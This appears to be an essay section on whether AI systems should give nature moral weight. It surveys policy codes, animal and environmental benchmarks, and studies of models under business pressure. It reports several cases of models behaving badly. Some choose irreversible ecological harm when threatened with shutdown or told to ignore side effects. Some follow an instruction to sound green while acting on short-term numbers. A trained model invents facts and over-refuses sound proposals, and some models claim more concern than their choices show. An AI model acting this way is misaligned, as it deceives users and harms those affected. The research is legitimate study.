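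UNESCO goes further in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021. One of the document's four values is the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems. UNESCO's reasons for this value are mostly indirect. It says that people and other living beings need healthy ecosystems to enjoy the benefits of AI, and that damaging the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment would be bad for humankind as a whole. Taken alone, the wording of the value still sounds ecocentric, because only something with a good of its own can flourish.

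The Recommendation contains a strong practical rule that nobody should use AI where its impact on the environment would be disproportionate. But it is mainly about the environmental effects of building and running AI, such as carbon emissions and the use of natural resources, and less about the values inside a model. It also doesn't bind governments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter sorts the largest risks into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter includes the environment and "non-human welfare" among its examples of what these risks may affect. Developers can therefore consider animals and ecosystems in their assessments, but under headings that are about people.

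Developers who sign that chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Any of these could devastate nature, though none is about nature itself. A model that gave thousands of landowners slightly worse advice about draining wetlands would probably not fall under any of the four.

### Tests about animals and environmental advice

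A developer's document shows what the developer wants, but Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the one they wrote. Researchers therefore have to test models directly, and the best-known tests of attitudes to non-humans are about animals. In 2025, for example, Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues introduced AnimalHarmBench, which scores whether a model's answers make harm to animals more or less likely.

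Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested models on about a thousand statements that favoured some species over others. The models were good at recognising such statements but rarely condemned them. When they had to choose whom to save, they picked one human over several animals more often than people did. They showed no preference between a human and an animal of equal mental capacity, which suggests that capacity affected their choices more than species did. If they do go by mental capacity, they would presumably give plants and rivers very little weight, but a study of animals can't confirm that.

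Hamish van der Ven and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic about the causes of environmental problems and what to do about them. The answers favoured modest changes over radical ones, relied heavily on Western science and largely left out Indigenous knowledge. Those chatbots are now several generations old, and a bias in advice isn't the same as a view about what has moral standing. Still, a model that seldom mentions Indigenous knowledge is unlikely to tell a user that a river has guardians.

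### Betting on the mantis shrimp

Bioaligned Labs, a non-profit founded by the scientist Trent Northen, wants to train AI systems to value living things. In *Bioalignment* (March 2026), the first of two studies, Northen and Wang gave ten language models 50 engineering problems about materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. Each problem came with three biological sources of ideas and three synthetic ones. To find a light material stronger than carbon fibre, for instance, engineers might study the club of a mantis shrimp or the silk of bagworm larvae, or they might run computer simulations or search a patent database.

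Each model estimated the probability that each source would lead to something better than the best existing technology. A model's score was its average estimate for the biological sources minus its average for the synthetic ones, so averages of 50 percent and 30 percent would give a score of +0.20.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at +0.22, but Northen and Wang advise caution about its first place because it had helped to write the problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second, at +0.16, and the small open model Mistral 7B third, at +0.06. The other seven models scored between −0.03 and −0.14. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash came last, and the gap between the two Gemini models suggests that the scores don't reflect a settled company policy.

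These scores reflect the models' forecasts about where useful ideas will come from, not their moral concern for nature. A mining executive might expect excellent ideas from the mantis shrimp and have no qualms about wiping it out, while a conservationist might expect more from the patent database. Northen and Wang designed the problems so that both kinds of source would be equally plausible, but nobody knows the true odds, so a negative score could reflect either a bias against biology or a correct forecast.

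Northen and Wang also trained the small model Llama 3B on papers about biology and technology inspired by it, which moved its score from −0.141 to −0.009. This shows that a modest amount of text can change a model's forecasts. The model may simply have learned from the papers that such technology often works. Northen and Wang say they don't know how the scores relate to what a model would do in practice.

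They hope that AI systems will preserve organisms as poorly understood sources of solutions. This is an instrumental reason for preserving them, and not a very secure one. An AI system that valued the buckwheat on this basis could let it go extinct once chemists had copied its useful compounds or established that it had none.

### Decisions under pressure

The second study, *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026), comes closer to testing how models act. Northen and Wang note that models nearly always give the green answer to an obvious environmental dilemma, and they wanted to know whether models would still do so under business pressure. With the help of AI, they wrote scenarios in which a model has to make an operational decision. At least one option has good results all round, and at least one does irreversible harm for a quick gain.

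Each scenario appears at six levels of pressure, from neutral to maximum. At the levels in between, the model might be given a performance target, told that only the target counts, threatened with decommissioning or instructed to ignore side effects. Northen and Wang used 40 scenarios at each level. They classed 22 of them as irreversible and counted how often the model chose the harmful option in those 22.

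They compared the standard version of Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with three versions that had received light, medium or heavy extra training on texts about decisions that benefit people, the biosphere and AI systems together. The texts included 198 evaluations of World Bank projects, rewritten as stories about decisions. The table shows in how many of 22 scenarios each version chose irreversible harm when it had to answer at once.

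| Pressure | Standard | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target as the only measure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Overall score** | **0.250** | **0.004** | **0.027** | **0.086** |

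The overall score runs from 0, for a model that never chose irreversible harm, to 1, for one that always did. It is an average of the rates at the six levels, with the first and last levels counting half as much as the others. For the standard version, the rates were 0, 0, 9.1, 13.6, 63.6 and 77.3 percent, which gives a score of 0.250.

Light training cut the rate at maximum pressure from 77 percent to 4.5 percent. All four versions went ahead in each of 16 further scenarios where Northen and Wang thought going ahead was right, so the trained versions hadn't just learned to refuse everything. Some of those scenarios involved killing crop pests or pathogens, so the training wasn't meant to produce a strict biocentrist. The training also didn't make the model worse at a short test of general knowledge.

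The results were less impressive when the models could write a short answer before choosing. The standard version then chose irreversible harm in 18 percent of scenarios with no pressure and in 91 percent under maximum pressure. The lightly trained version chose it in 32 percent under maximum pressure. In about half the cases, though, the answer hit a length limit before the model had clearly chosen, and the researchers had to make it pick an option.

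Northen and Wang also told the models to open every answer with warm words about sustainability but base their decisions on short-term business results. Under this instruction, the standard version's score rose to 0.973, and it chose irreversible harm in 91 percent of scenarios even without other pressure. The lightly trained version's score rose only to 0.068, the medium one's to 0.309 and the heavy one's to 0.595. So a company can't easily undo the light training with a single prompt of this kind, though Northen and Wang didn't search for the most effective prompt.

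### Whether heavier training backfires

Surprisingly, the heavily trained version did worst of the three, which Northen and Wang treat as one of their main findings. The models' overall scores fell in the same order when they wrote short answers and when they had been told to sound pro-environment. If this finding holds up, a developer can't make concern for nature more reliable just by adding more training.

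There are reasons to doubt it. The light and heavy versions differed by only six scenarios at maximum pressure, and the researchers ran each test once. When they re-ran the medium version with more precise arithmetic, its failures at maximum pressure fell from four to one, the same as the light version's. Updating a piece of software moved the standard version's score from 0.250 to 0.196, a shift more than half the size of the gap between the light and heavy versions. The heavy training also differed from the light training in several ways, so it isn't clear which of them would explain the gap. The benefit of some training over none is much larger than these shifts and therefore more believable.

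### Nature, people or obedience

A low score doesn't show that a model values nature for its own sake. The better option in these scenarios is supposed to be good for people as well as the biosphere, so an anthropocentrist who thought about the long term would choose it too. The irreversible harm also may not be to nature, since the scenarios cover the welfare of people, the biosphere and AI systems, and a decision could sacrifice any of them.

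Northen and Wang wrote 64 scenarios in which helping one of these interests means harming another. At maximum pressure, the lightly trained version made what they counted as the wrong choice in 37.5 percent of these and the heavily trained one in 51.6 percent. They haven't yet published which interests the models gave up for which. Those results would show much more about how nature figures in the models' decisions. Testing whether a model counts nature directly would still require a choice like the haul road, where the plants die on one route and no person or animal is worse off on either.

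A high score is also ambiguous. Northen and Wang suggest that pressure can strip away a model's trained responses and expose an underlying bias. But the standard version changed its behaviour only slightly when it faced decommissioning, making three harmful choices out of 22. It made 14 when instructed to ignore side effects. That looks at least as much like obedience as indifference. OpenAI's current rules let a user set aside the principle about side effects, so a model could score badly on this test partly because it followed instructions as its developer intended. Critics of such obedience would have to say which instructions a model should resist for nature's sake, and how it should tell a reckless order from a decision its user is entitled to make.

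### Twenty-one deployed models

In September 2026, Northen and Wang ran the scenarios on 21 models that anyone can use over the internet, letting them reason for as long as they needed before choosing. Scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 0.000, and the next five lowest scores were between 0.114 and 0.232. The specially trained Qwen models shouldn't be ranked with these because the researchers tested them by a different method.

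A separate run that day covered 11 open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.223, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.596 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.786. Three others failed to give a definite answer so often that Northen and Wang withheld their scores.

The perfect scores are hard to interpret. A model may score zero because it would resist any pressure, or because the pressure in these scenarios was too weak. Claude models also helped write the scenarios, and Northen and Wang accept that this could have given other Claude models an advantage. A model may find it easier to spot the intended answer in text written by a closely related model.

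Outsiders can't check this, because the researchers keep the scenarios private to stop developers from training on them. That is a sensible precaution, but readers have to trust that a group promoting this kind of training wrote fair questions. The group has published its scoring code and the trained models, and offers developers an audited re-run.

Northen and Wang tested whether models act on the concern they express for living things by comparing each model's rating of its own concern with its choices. Only 11 of the 21 models gave a usable rating. Six of those claimed more concern than their choices showed, and the other five were consistent. These figures support a narrower claim than Northen and Wang's conclusion that most of the leading models express concern for living things but abandon it under pressure.

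## Protecting nature only for the sake of humans and animals

An AI system that gives no weight to plants or rivers themselves can still have strong reasons to protect them. Forests store carbon, hold soil in place and shelter animals that can suffer. People drink from rivers, fish in them, hold ceremonies beside them and want their grandchildren to know them. Indirect counting includes all these reasons, and the interests of future people and animals.

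Protecting nature only for the sake of humans and animals also has practical advantages. An AI developer wouldn't have to decide whether a buckwheat plant has interests, or explain why a thermostat has none. It would also be harder to justify shutting local people out of a forest for the forest's own sake, a risk that Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) note in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*. They wrote it for IPBES, the body through which governments assess research on biodiversity.

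If indirect counting nearly always led to the same decisions as direct counting, developers would have little reason to take on the harder theory.

### The convergence hypothesis

Bryan Norton, the philosopher who objected to Taylor's principle of minimum wrong, thinks people will usually make the same decisions whether they protect nature for its own sake or only for the sake of humans. His *convergence hypothesis* in *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997) is that people who consider the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a consistent and reasonable defender of nature's own value can also accept.

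Norton's "weak anthropocentrism" counts material goods such as timber, but also beauty, solitude, religious experience and whatever later generations may come to love. Since nobody knows exactly what those generations will want, the safest policy is to keep whole ecosystems working. Ecocentrists want that too, though they will disagree with a company that cares only about timber. One of Norton's examples is a compromise over wolves in Norway, in which farmers accept some wolves and deep ecologists accept compensation for the farmers and the removal of problem wolves from farmland.

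Rolston replies in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics* with cases where the two sides seem to disagree. Two to three million American ducks and geese a year used to die slowly after swallowing lead shot, with little effect on the total population. Rolston thinks that hunters who cared only about people had no good reason to switch to steel shot. This counts against anthropocentrism, but an AI that cared about animals would have objected to the lead.

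His example of the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly is harder for a view that counts nature only indirectly. This rare insect stood in the way of a hospital in California. Norton would presumably say that future people have an interest in hearing the fly buzz, but Rolston doubts this would persuade anyone. A sentientist could count the flies' own interests if flies feel anything, but those would rarely outweigh patients' needs.

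In Nepal, soldiers stop poor villagers from grazing cattle or cutting timber in Chitwan National Park, partly to protect tigers. Rolston supports the restrictions and expects the villagers would vote to get rid of the tigers if they could. The two approaches may well give different answers here, but many people will think that hungry villagers should come first, so the case doesn't clearly favour Rolston's view.

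Norton accepts that human interests and those of other species only "usually" converge. In *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995), Brian Steverson argued that Norton hadn't established even general agreement on policy, because Norton judges each case in its context and so can't promise to protect every species. The hypothesis, which Norton calls empirical, is also hard to test because it covers only "reasonable" defenders of nature, and his supporters could dismiss anyone who disagrees as unreasonable.

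Katie McShane accepted convergence for the sake of argument but thought that anthropocentrists couldn't truly love nature if they valued it only for serving human interests. Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, replied that he loves wolves, his dog Max and Van Gogh's paintings without thinking that their value is independent of people. This is a fair reply about love, but motives also affect what people do when circumstances change. Rolston imagines John, who saves whales because he admires them, and Jack, who saves them because he runs a tour boat. If the tourists stop coming, Jack has no reason to continue. An AI that protected nature only for its benefits to humans and animals would also have no reason to continue if those benefits ended, though it would count many more benefits than Jack does.

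### What people say they value

The IPBES assessment sorts nature's values into instrumental, intrinsic and relational values. Of the valuation studies it reviewed, 74 percent focused on instrumental values, 20 percent on intrinsic values and 6 percent on relational values, according to IPBES's *Decisions Based on Narrow Set of Market Values of Nature* (2022). These figures don't show how many people hold each kind of value.

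Gainsburg, Roy and Cunningham (2023) surveyed 12,000 people in 12 countries for *An examination of how six reasons for valuing nature are endorsed*. Health was the most or second most popular reason in every country. Intrinsic value ranked in the middle, and moral reasons came last overall. But moral reasons and reasons based on personal identity were the best predictors of green shopping and activism, while belief in intrinsic value was the weakest. Many people apparently agree that nature has intrinsic value but don't do much about it.

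The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures how far people's moral concern extends. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked people to place each of 30 entities in one of four zones, scored from 3 for the inner circle to 0 for outside moral concern, so totals can range from 0 to 90. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44. They put family and friends first. They ranked highly sentient animals above parts of the environment, but placed less sentient animals below the environment, followed by plants and finally villains. A strict sentientist wouldn't rank any part of the environment above an animal that can feel. But the sample was small, and the participants may have been thinking of everything that lives in those environments.

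Some people even rank nature above other humans. In three American studies with 985 participants, Joshua Rottman, Charlie Crimston and Stylianos Syropoulos (2021) found that over a third gave animals and ecosystems more moral worth than people from marginalised or stigmatised groups. These "tree-huggers" had no more moral concern in total than the "human-lovers" who did the reverse. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, extended the work to surveys of more than 640,000 people around the world. At least 25 percent valued nature over humans and about 35 percent valued humans over nature, but they found no consistent evidence that concern for one came at the expense of the other.

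The results of policy polls depend heavily on the choices offered. In Green Economy Coalition's *Global Green Attitudes Survey 2025* (2025), 84 percent would choose stronger environmental protection even if it slowed growth. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026) reports that 48 percent of people across 15 markets gave the two goals equal priority when that was an option, up from 16 percent in 2017.

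Support for protecting nature also doesn't show why people want it protected. Ipsos' *Global Commons Survey 2024* found that 72 percent of people across 18 large economies would make it a crime for business leaders or officials to approve actions likely to cause severe damage to nature and climate. In the same survey, 74 percent thought human health was closely connected to nature's, so many may have wanted the law for people's sake. UBC Psychology's *Nature is a bipartisan love affair* reports that when researchers asked more than 1,500 Americans to explain in their own words why they care about nature, the main reasons were survival, beauty and future generations.

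### Why a preference isn't a claim

Developers often train AI models on human preferences. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer trains the AI to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that this method technically does not favor any particular set of values. The AI will learn to care about nature roughly as much as the raters' choices suggest. That may be less than the raters actually care, because they judge answers and may never see what happens to a wetland after someone follows the advice.

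Even a perfect record of people's preferences would leave out any claim that nature has of its own. Suppose 60 residents want to drain a marsh and 40 want to keep it for its own sake. An AI that adds up equally strong preferences counts 60 against 40 and gives the marsh itself no weight. If 10 of the 40 move away, the AI's case for keeping the marsh gets weaker, although the marsh hasn't changed. The 40 would say that the AI had misunderstood them, since they don't think the reason to keep the marsh is that they want it kept. If the marsh had a claim of its own, that claim would still count after they had all left.

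Preferences can nevertheless protect nature very well. Millions of people want tigers to survive, and together their wishes could easily count for more than a small moral weight given to the species itself. A sentientist will also deny that the AI has missed anything, because on that view the marsh has no moral claim.

Some researchers want AI to pursue broader aims than satisfying preferences. Laukkonen and colleagues propose "human and ecological flourishing", but they explain flourishing in terms of human goods such as health, meaning and close relationships. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing AI within an economy that caps resource use and aims at human wellbeing and sustainability instead of growth. Such caps could protect a great deal of nature even if no one values it for its own sake.

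### The value of waiting

Indirect counting can also protect a plant that has no known use. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who may learn more later should be wary of irreversible choices. The benefit of keeping a choice open is often called *option value*.

Suppose a company could develop a site now and gain 100, but doing so would destroy a rare plant. The plant has a 20 percent chance of being worth 300, perhaps as a source of medicine, and is otherwise worth nothing. The company could instead wait for scientists to study the plant before deciding, but the delay would reduce the gain from development to 90.

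| Choice | Plant proves valuable (20%) | Plant proves worthless (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Commit to keeping the plant | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait, then decide | 300 | 90 | 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 90 = 132 |

If the only choices are to develop now or keep the plant for good, developing is better, by 100 to 60. But waiting is better than either. If the plant has a probability *p* of being valuable, waiting yields 300*p* + 90(1 − *p*), which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. An AI that cared only about people would therefore have a reason to delay development even if the plant was probably useless.

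The advantage depends on learning more about the plant. If nobody studies it, the company will face the same choice later, with only 90 to gain from development. If scientists do study it, four times out of five they will find nothing useful and the company will go ahead. Option value therefore often protects the plant only while people are uncertain about it.

A seed bank could remove even that protection. If stored seeds preserved the whole possible benefit at almost no cost, the company could develop now and keep the seeds, for an expected value of 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 160.

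### Penalties for irreversible side effects

AI researchers have tried to build a similar caution into machines. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it finish its task faster. Nobody told the robot to value the vase, and designers can't list everything it shouldn't break. One solution is to subtract a general penalty for side effects from the robot's score:

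score = reward for the task − penalty weight × side effects

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 basing the penalty on which situations the machine could still bring about, compared with those it could have brought about had it done nothing. After breaking the vase, for example, the machine can no longer bring about any situation in which the vase is intact. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in a machine's ability to achieve other goals, which could be chosen at random. In 2020 they reported that this reduced side effects in SafeLife, a simulated world of growing and changing patterns.

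At Rhyolite Ridge, a planning system with such a penalty might take the longer haul road even if it had no information about the buckwheat's uses. But its designers would have to decide how large to make the penalty and which changes to count, since almost every action is irreversible in some detail. A penalty on all permanent change would protect a rubbish heap as well as a wildflower. The designers would also have to choose what the system compares the world with. If it compares the world with how it was at the start, it may stop other people from changing things. One of Krakovna's tests checks whether a system will take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry person from eating it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing avoids this problem, but then the penalty gives the system no reason to rescue a plant from drought.

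Researchers tested these penalties mostly in small simulated worlds, and developers of today's language models rely more on other methods. Laukkonen and colleagues list unintended side effects among the risks of AI, and include evaluations, training on written principles and human oversight among the typical remedies. Written principles are more flexible than a formula but easier to override. For example, the standard model in Northen and Wang's tests chose irreversible harm much more often when told to ignore side effects.

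### Where the indirect reasons run out

There might be a moss that grows on only one wet rock, feeds no animal and that no one has ever seen. Because it is unstudied, it might contain an undiscovered useful compound, which gives it some option value. But if the chance of that is one in 10,000 and the other figures stay the same, waiting is worth about 90.02, well below the 100 from developing now. Rolston thinks many of the world's millions of species are of little or no use to people. An AI that counted only people and animals could let such a species go extinct without regret, as Routley's last man might.

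If species are protected only because they are useful, even a useful species can lose its protection when a substitute is available. Himes, Muraca and colleagues (2023), in *Why nature matters*, reviewed 239 publications and concluded that things with instrumental value are replaceable in principle, though not always in practice. Chemists might copy the buckwheat's compounds, and another shrub might feed the same insects equally well. Better technology, including AI, will probably make such substitutes more common. Relational values are less vulnerable to substitution, since the Western Shoshone wouldn't accept a replica of Cave Spring, but these values protect only places that people have a relationship with.

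Concern for animals can even be a reason not to protect a habitat. Many wild animals die soon after birth or hatching, and some sentientists think that nature therefore contains more suffering than happiness. An AI that agreed might favour replacing a forest with a car park. The conclusion is very uncertain because nobody knows how to add up these experiences reliably, but it still makes animal welfare a less dependable reason for protecting wild places than it first appears.

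People's preferences can also change, and Pascual and colleagues describe specific values as malleable. An AI designed to satisfy preferences could save a meadow for the people who love it, or it could persuade them to stop caring about it. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, so such persuasion could reach many of them. Developers can forbid manipulation and tell the AI to consider what people would want if they were well informed. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover a generation that grows up without meadows and doesn't miss them.

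Norton could say that those people have lost part of their birthright, as he says of communities that give up their wolves for a few sheep. He would then have to explain why meadows would be good for people who don't want them. He might point to better health or a richer life, but a good enough substitute could provide those too. If he said instead that meadows are worth loving whatever people want, he would be close to Rolston's view.

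## Giving nature weight of its own in an AI's values

A developer that found the indirect reasons too weak could tell its models that nature matters in itself. Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, whose 2021 review found little about non-humans in AI ethics, called for something like this in a two-page paper in 2023. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, they want computer scientists to find ways for AI systems to take account of non-humans' moral value. Developers usually teach an AI what people value by having it learn from their choices and comments. A peat bog makes no choices, so Baum and Owe suggest exploring proxies, which might mean people who speak for it or measurements of its condition.

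Their argument supports counting sentient animals better than it supports counting ecosystems. They point out that humans aren't the only beings that can feel pleasure and pain or have a life worth living, but that is no reason to count a place that feels nothing. Yet the wording they proposed for statements of AI principles, reprinted in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, includes such places by making the main aim of AI the flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment". An article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) explains that people can give non-humans moral consideration without agreeing on which ones deserve it. That helps to build a coalition, but an AI that has to choose between animals and an ecosystem needs more definite guidance.

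Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, offers a fuller argument:

1. AI should not harm humans.
2. Harming the biosphere harms humans, because people depend on it as organs depend on a body.
3. So AI should not harm the biosphere.

Korecki acknowledges that this argument is anthropocentric. It also protects less than it seems to, because Korecki treats death as a normal part of the biosphere's cycles and defines harm as breaking those cycles or destroying living systems beyond their ability to recover. Clearing the Amazon would count as harm, but losing one rare moss probably wouldn't. Korecki adds that harming the biosphere would be wrong in itself if the biosphere had moral rights, but doesn't show that it has any.

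In a more recent proposal, "planet-centered AI", Pérez-Ortiz (2026, *Position*) wants developers to treat the health and limits of ecosystems as design constraints, instead of inferring them from harm to people. Such harm is often delayed, so an AI that watches only for it may react too late. This is a good reason to monitor ecosystems directly even if they don't matter for their own sake, just as doctors monitor blood pressure for the sake of the patient.

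### The sentientist alternative

Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026) would extend AI's concern to all sentient beings but to nothing else. The organisation describes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, models would avoid trivialising animal suffering in what they write. At the middle level, an AI would avoid causing significant suffering or frustrating important interests whenever this required little sacrifice. For example, a self-driving car might take a slightly different route. At the highest level, AI systems would make large sacrifices in other goals to avoid harming sentient beings.

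A developer could easily extend the middle level to plants and species by telling its models to avoid destroying them when that requires only a small sacrifice. At Rhyolite Ridge, this might justify the longer haul road. Animal Ethics would object that the buckwheat has no interests to protect. So the disagreement is about what counts morally, and the same training methods would work for either view.

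Developers could also take no side. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that they should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. He also asks whose interests should count, including those of future people and animals, and that question is hard to answer neutrally.

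### Adding nature to the objective

Suppose a council asks an AI agent to choose a site for 500 homes. The cheapest site is a 100-hectare peat bog that hardly anyone visits, but it contains a moss found nowhere else. The homes could also go on a disused industrial estate, but cleaning up the soil would make that more expensive.

One way to make the agent count the bog is to add a term to the score it tries to maximise:

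score = benefit to people + weight × condition of nature

Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, propose a version of this called Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback. Today's models learn partly from human ratings. They would add information from environmental sensors, climate models, databases of products' environmental impacts, Indigenous knowledge shared with communities' consent, and scientists' estimates of safe limits for nine Earth systems. Morris and Peng accept that nobody can combine carbon levels, extinctions and water shortages into one number without making value judgements, so they would show people the trade-offs and let them choose. That works when an AI is advising people, but reinforcement learning normally needs a single score, so somebody still has to decide during training how much each measure counts.

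Somebody also has to decide what to measure. In this invented example, the agent compares three plans for the bog.

| Plan | Living plant matter above ground | Plant species on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bog alone | 1,000 tonnes | 40 |
| Drain it and plant spruce | 15,000 tonnes | 15 |
| Drain it for homes with gardens and a wooded park | 4,000 tonnes | 400 |

An agent that maximised biomass would plant spruce on a bog, because most of the bog's carbon is in its peat, which is dead and so doesn't count as biomass. Something similar happened in northern Scotland in the 1980s, when tax relief for forestry encouraged investors to drain parts of the Flow Country, one of the world's great blanket bogs, and plant North American conifers.

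An agent that maximised the number of species would build the homes, because gardeners bring in plants from all over the world. Ecologists who surveyed 61 gardens in Sheffield found 1,166 kinds of plant, about 70 percent of them not native to Britain. Using both measures wouldn't change the decision, since the gardens score higher than the bog on each. Measuring phylogenetic diversity on the site could favour the gardens even more, because a magnolia and a tree fern add long branches to the evolutionary tree.

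Counting species worldwide would work better, because the garden plants already grow elsewhere and the moss doesn't. But the agent could then drain the bog without penalty once a botanic garden had a healthy tray of the moss. The designers could add a term for intact bogs, but they would then have to define "intact". Each correction brings the score closer to what the designers care about, but a capable optimiser will search for whatever they left out.

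Targets work better when there is one main thing to measure. Morris and Peng contrast the Montreal Protocol, which reduced the chemicals that destroy ozone, with the Convention on Biological Diversity. Scientists could measure ozone loss and trace it to particular chemicals, but no single indicator measures all of biodiversity. By 2020, governments had not fully met any of the convention's 20 targets for that decade.

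### A limit on irreversible destruction

A developer could instead forbid certain outcomes, for example by telling the agent never to knowingly cause a species' extinction. The agent would then reject the bog and build on the industrial estate, however much money the council could save. A limit like this is also easier to audit than a score.

The ecologist Garry Rogers, in *Introducing the AI Biosphere Constitution*, proposes limits based on tipping points, extinctions and the boundaries of nine Earth systems. As an action approaches a threshold, the penalty for it rises without bound. A separate program on its own hardware checks each of the model's proposals against rules written in formal logic, so the model can't alter the rules. But to apply a ban on extinctions, the program needs a forecast about hydrology and plants, such as whether draining a bog will kill the last of a moss species.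 Rogers also reports that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine boundaries, and a penalty that becomes infinite at a boundary is little help in choosing between a bad action and a worse one beyond it.

Rogers's project is at an early stage. *A progress note from Phase One, April 2026* describes tests of the base model, Qwen3.5, before any extra training. *Constraining the Technosphere* (2026) presents a related design, Biosphere Sentinel, which combines refusal rules with rewards for helping the biosphere.

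Even a well-made limit would protect some things too much and others too little. A strict ban on causing extinctions would stop an AI from helping with a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes. It would also need a probability threshold, since almost any large project slightly raises the risk to some species. Yet it would not protect a bog whose plants all grow elsewhere, and the council could get around it with the same tray of moss.

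### Leaving it to the model's judgement

A developer could tell its models to give nature some weight and let them decide how much in each case, as Anthropic does for irreplaceable things. The agent would compare the saving with the loss, and might suggest building fewer homes on the bog's dry edge. It could also recognize that keeping a moss alive in a tray doesn't preserve the bog. But two models with the same instructions might give the bog different weight, and a determined user might persuade either of them to give it none.

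Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, tested whether judgement about land could survive that kind of pressure. They trained open models on a collection that included 934 documents, based on real papers, about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. Nature counts indirectly in these documents, which present it as useful to people and to AI, but the results still bear on whether a trained concern for nature can hold.

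In the most realistic test, a model played a risk analyst who had to approve or decline funding for building projects and other ventures. Northen and Wang wrote 27 poor proposals that would do serious ecological damage, but the proposals didn't name the damage. One described drainable peat only as black, spongy ground that shook underfoot. The table shows how often the original Qwen3.6-27B and the trained version declined these proposals.

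| Situation | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| Told it would be shut down if it missed its target for approvals | 16% | 72% |
| Same threat, plus an order to sound green but act on the numbers | 4% | 53% |

The original model identified the damage but approved the projects anyway. In one memo about refitting a trawler, it noted signs of fragile deep-sea coral but described the ecological concern as "irrelevant to our current operational mandate". Training made the model's judgement much steadier, though it still often failed under the third condition. However, the trained model invented facts about a proposal, such as species names or legal protections, in about a quarter of its answers, compared with a sixth for the original. It was also overcautious about reasonable proposals in one answer in ten, roughly three times as often as the original.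 Northen and Wang tested only these two models on the task, with no model of the same size given neutral extra training for comparison, so they can't rule out that other training would have had a similar effect.

### Following local law and communities

The agent could also treat the bog the way the law and the people connected with it do. It would check whether the bog was protected and whether anyone had a recognised duty to care for it, and would consult those people before recommending anything. This approach suits relational views, gives any legal guardians a real role, and doesn't require the developer to have a theory of what matters. Morris and Peng report that when the port at Whanganui got permission for dredging in 2025, officials had to consider the river's legal status, although the dredging went ahead.

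In the example, however, hardly anyone visits the bog, and the local authority is the council that wants to build on it. If no law protects the moss, deference leads the agent to choose the cheaper site. It could also lead the same agent to spare a bog on one side of a border and drain an identical one on the other. People who think the law should differ from place to place may accept that, but an ecocentrist won't.

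Korecki suggests that a language model could itself speak for an ecosystem in legal proceedings. It could do so cheaply for places that nobody else defends. But its developer would have decided what counts as good for a bog, and the model might displace guardians where they already exist.

### Ten percent credence in ecocentrism

All these designs leave open how much weight nature should get, and developers aren't sure that it should get any. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty often recommend treating it like uncertainty about facts. You estimate how likely each moral theory is to be true, work out how bad each option would be under each theory, and choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

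Suppose a developer has 10 percent credence in ecocentrism and 90 percent in theories on which the bog doesn't matter for its own sake. Moving the homes to the industrial estate lowers people's welfare by 10 units on every theory. Whether the move is worth it depends on how bad draining the bog is according to ecocentrism.

| Loss from draining, if ecocentrism is true | Expected loss from draining | Cost of protecting the bog | Better choice |
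|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 10 | Drain it |
| 100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 | Either |
| 200 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 10 | Protect it |

In general, if the credence is *p*, the loss is *L* and protecting the bog would reduce human welfare by *c*, protecting it is better when *pL* is greater than *c*. But *L* is hard to estimate. An ecocentrist can say that losing the bog is worse than losing a car park, but may have no view on how many units of human welfare it equals. The developer therefore has to choose an exchange rate between theories, and that choice determines whether protecting the bog comes out better. It can also let an unlikely theory dominate the decision. If someone insists that an extinction is as bad as losing a million units, even 0.1 percent credence produces an expected loss of 1,000 units.

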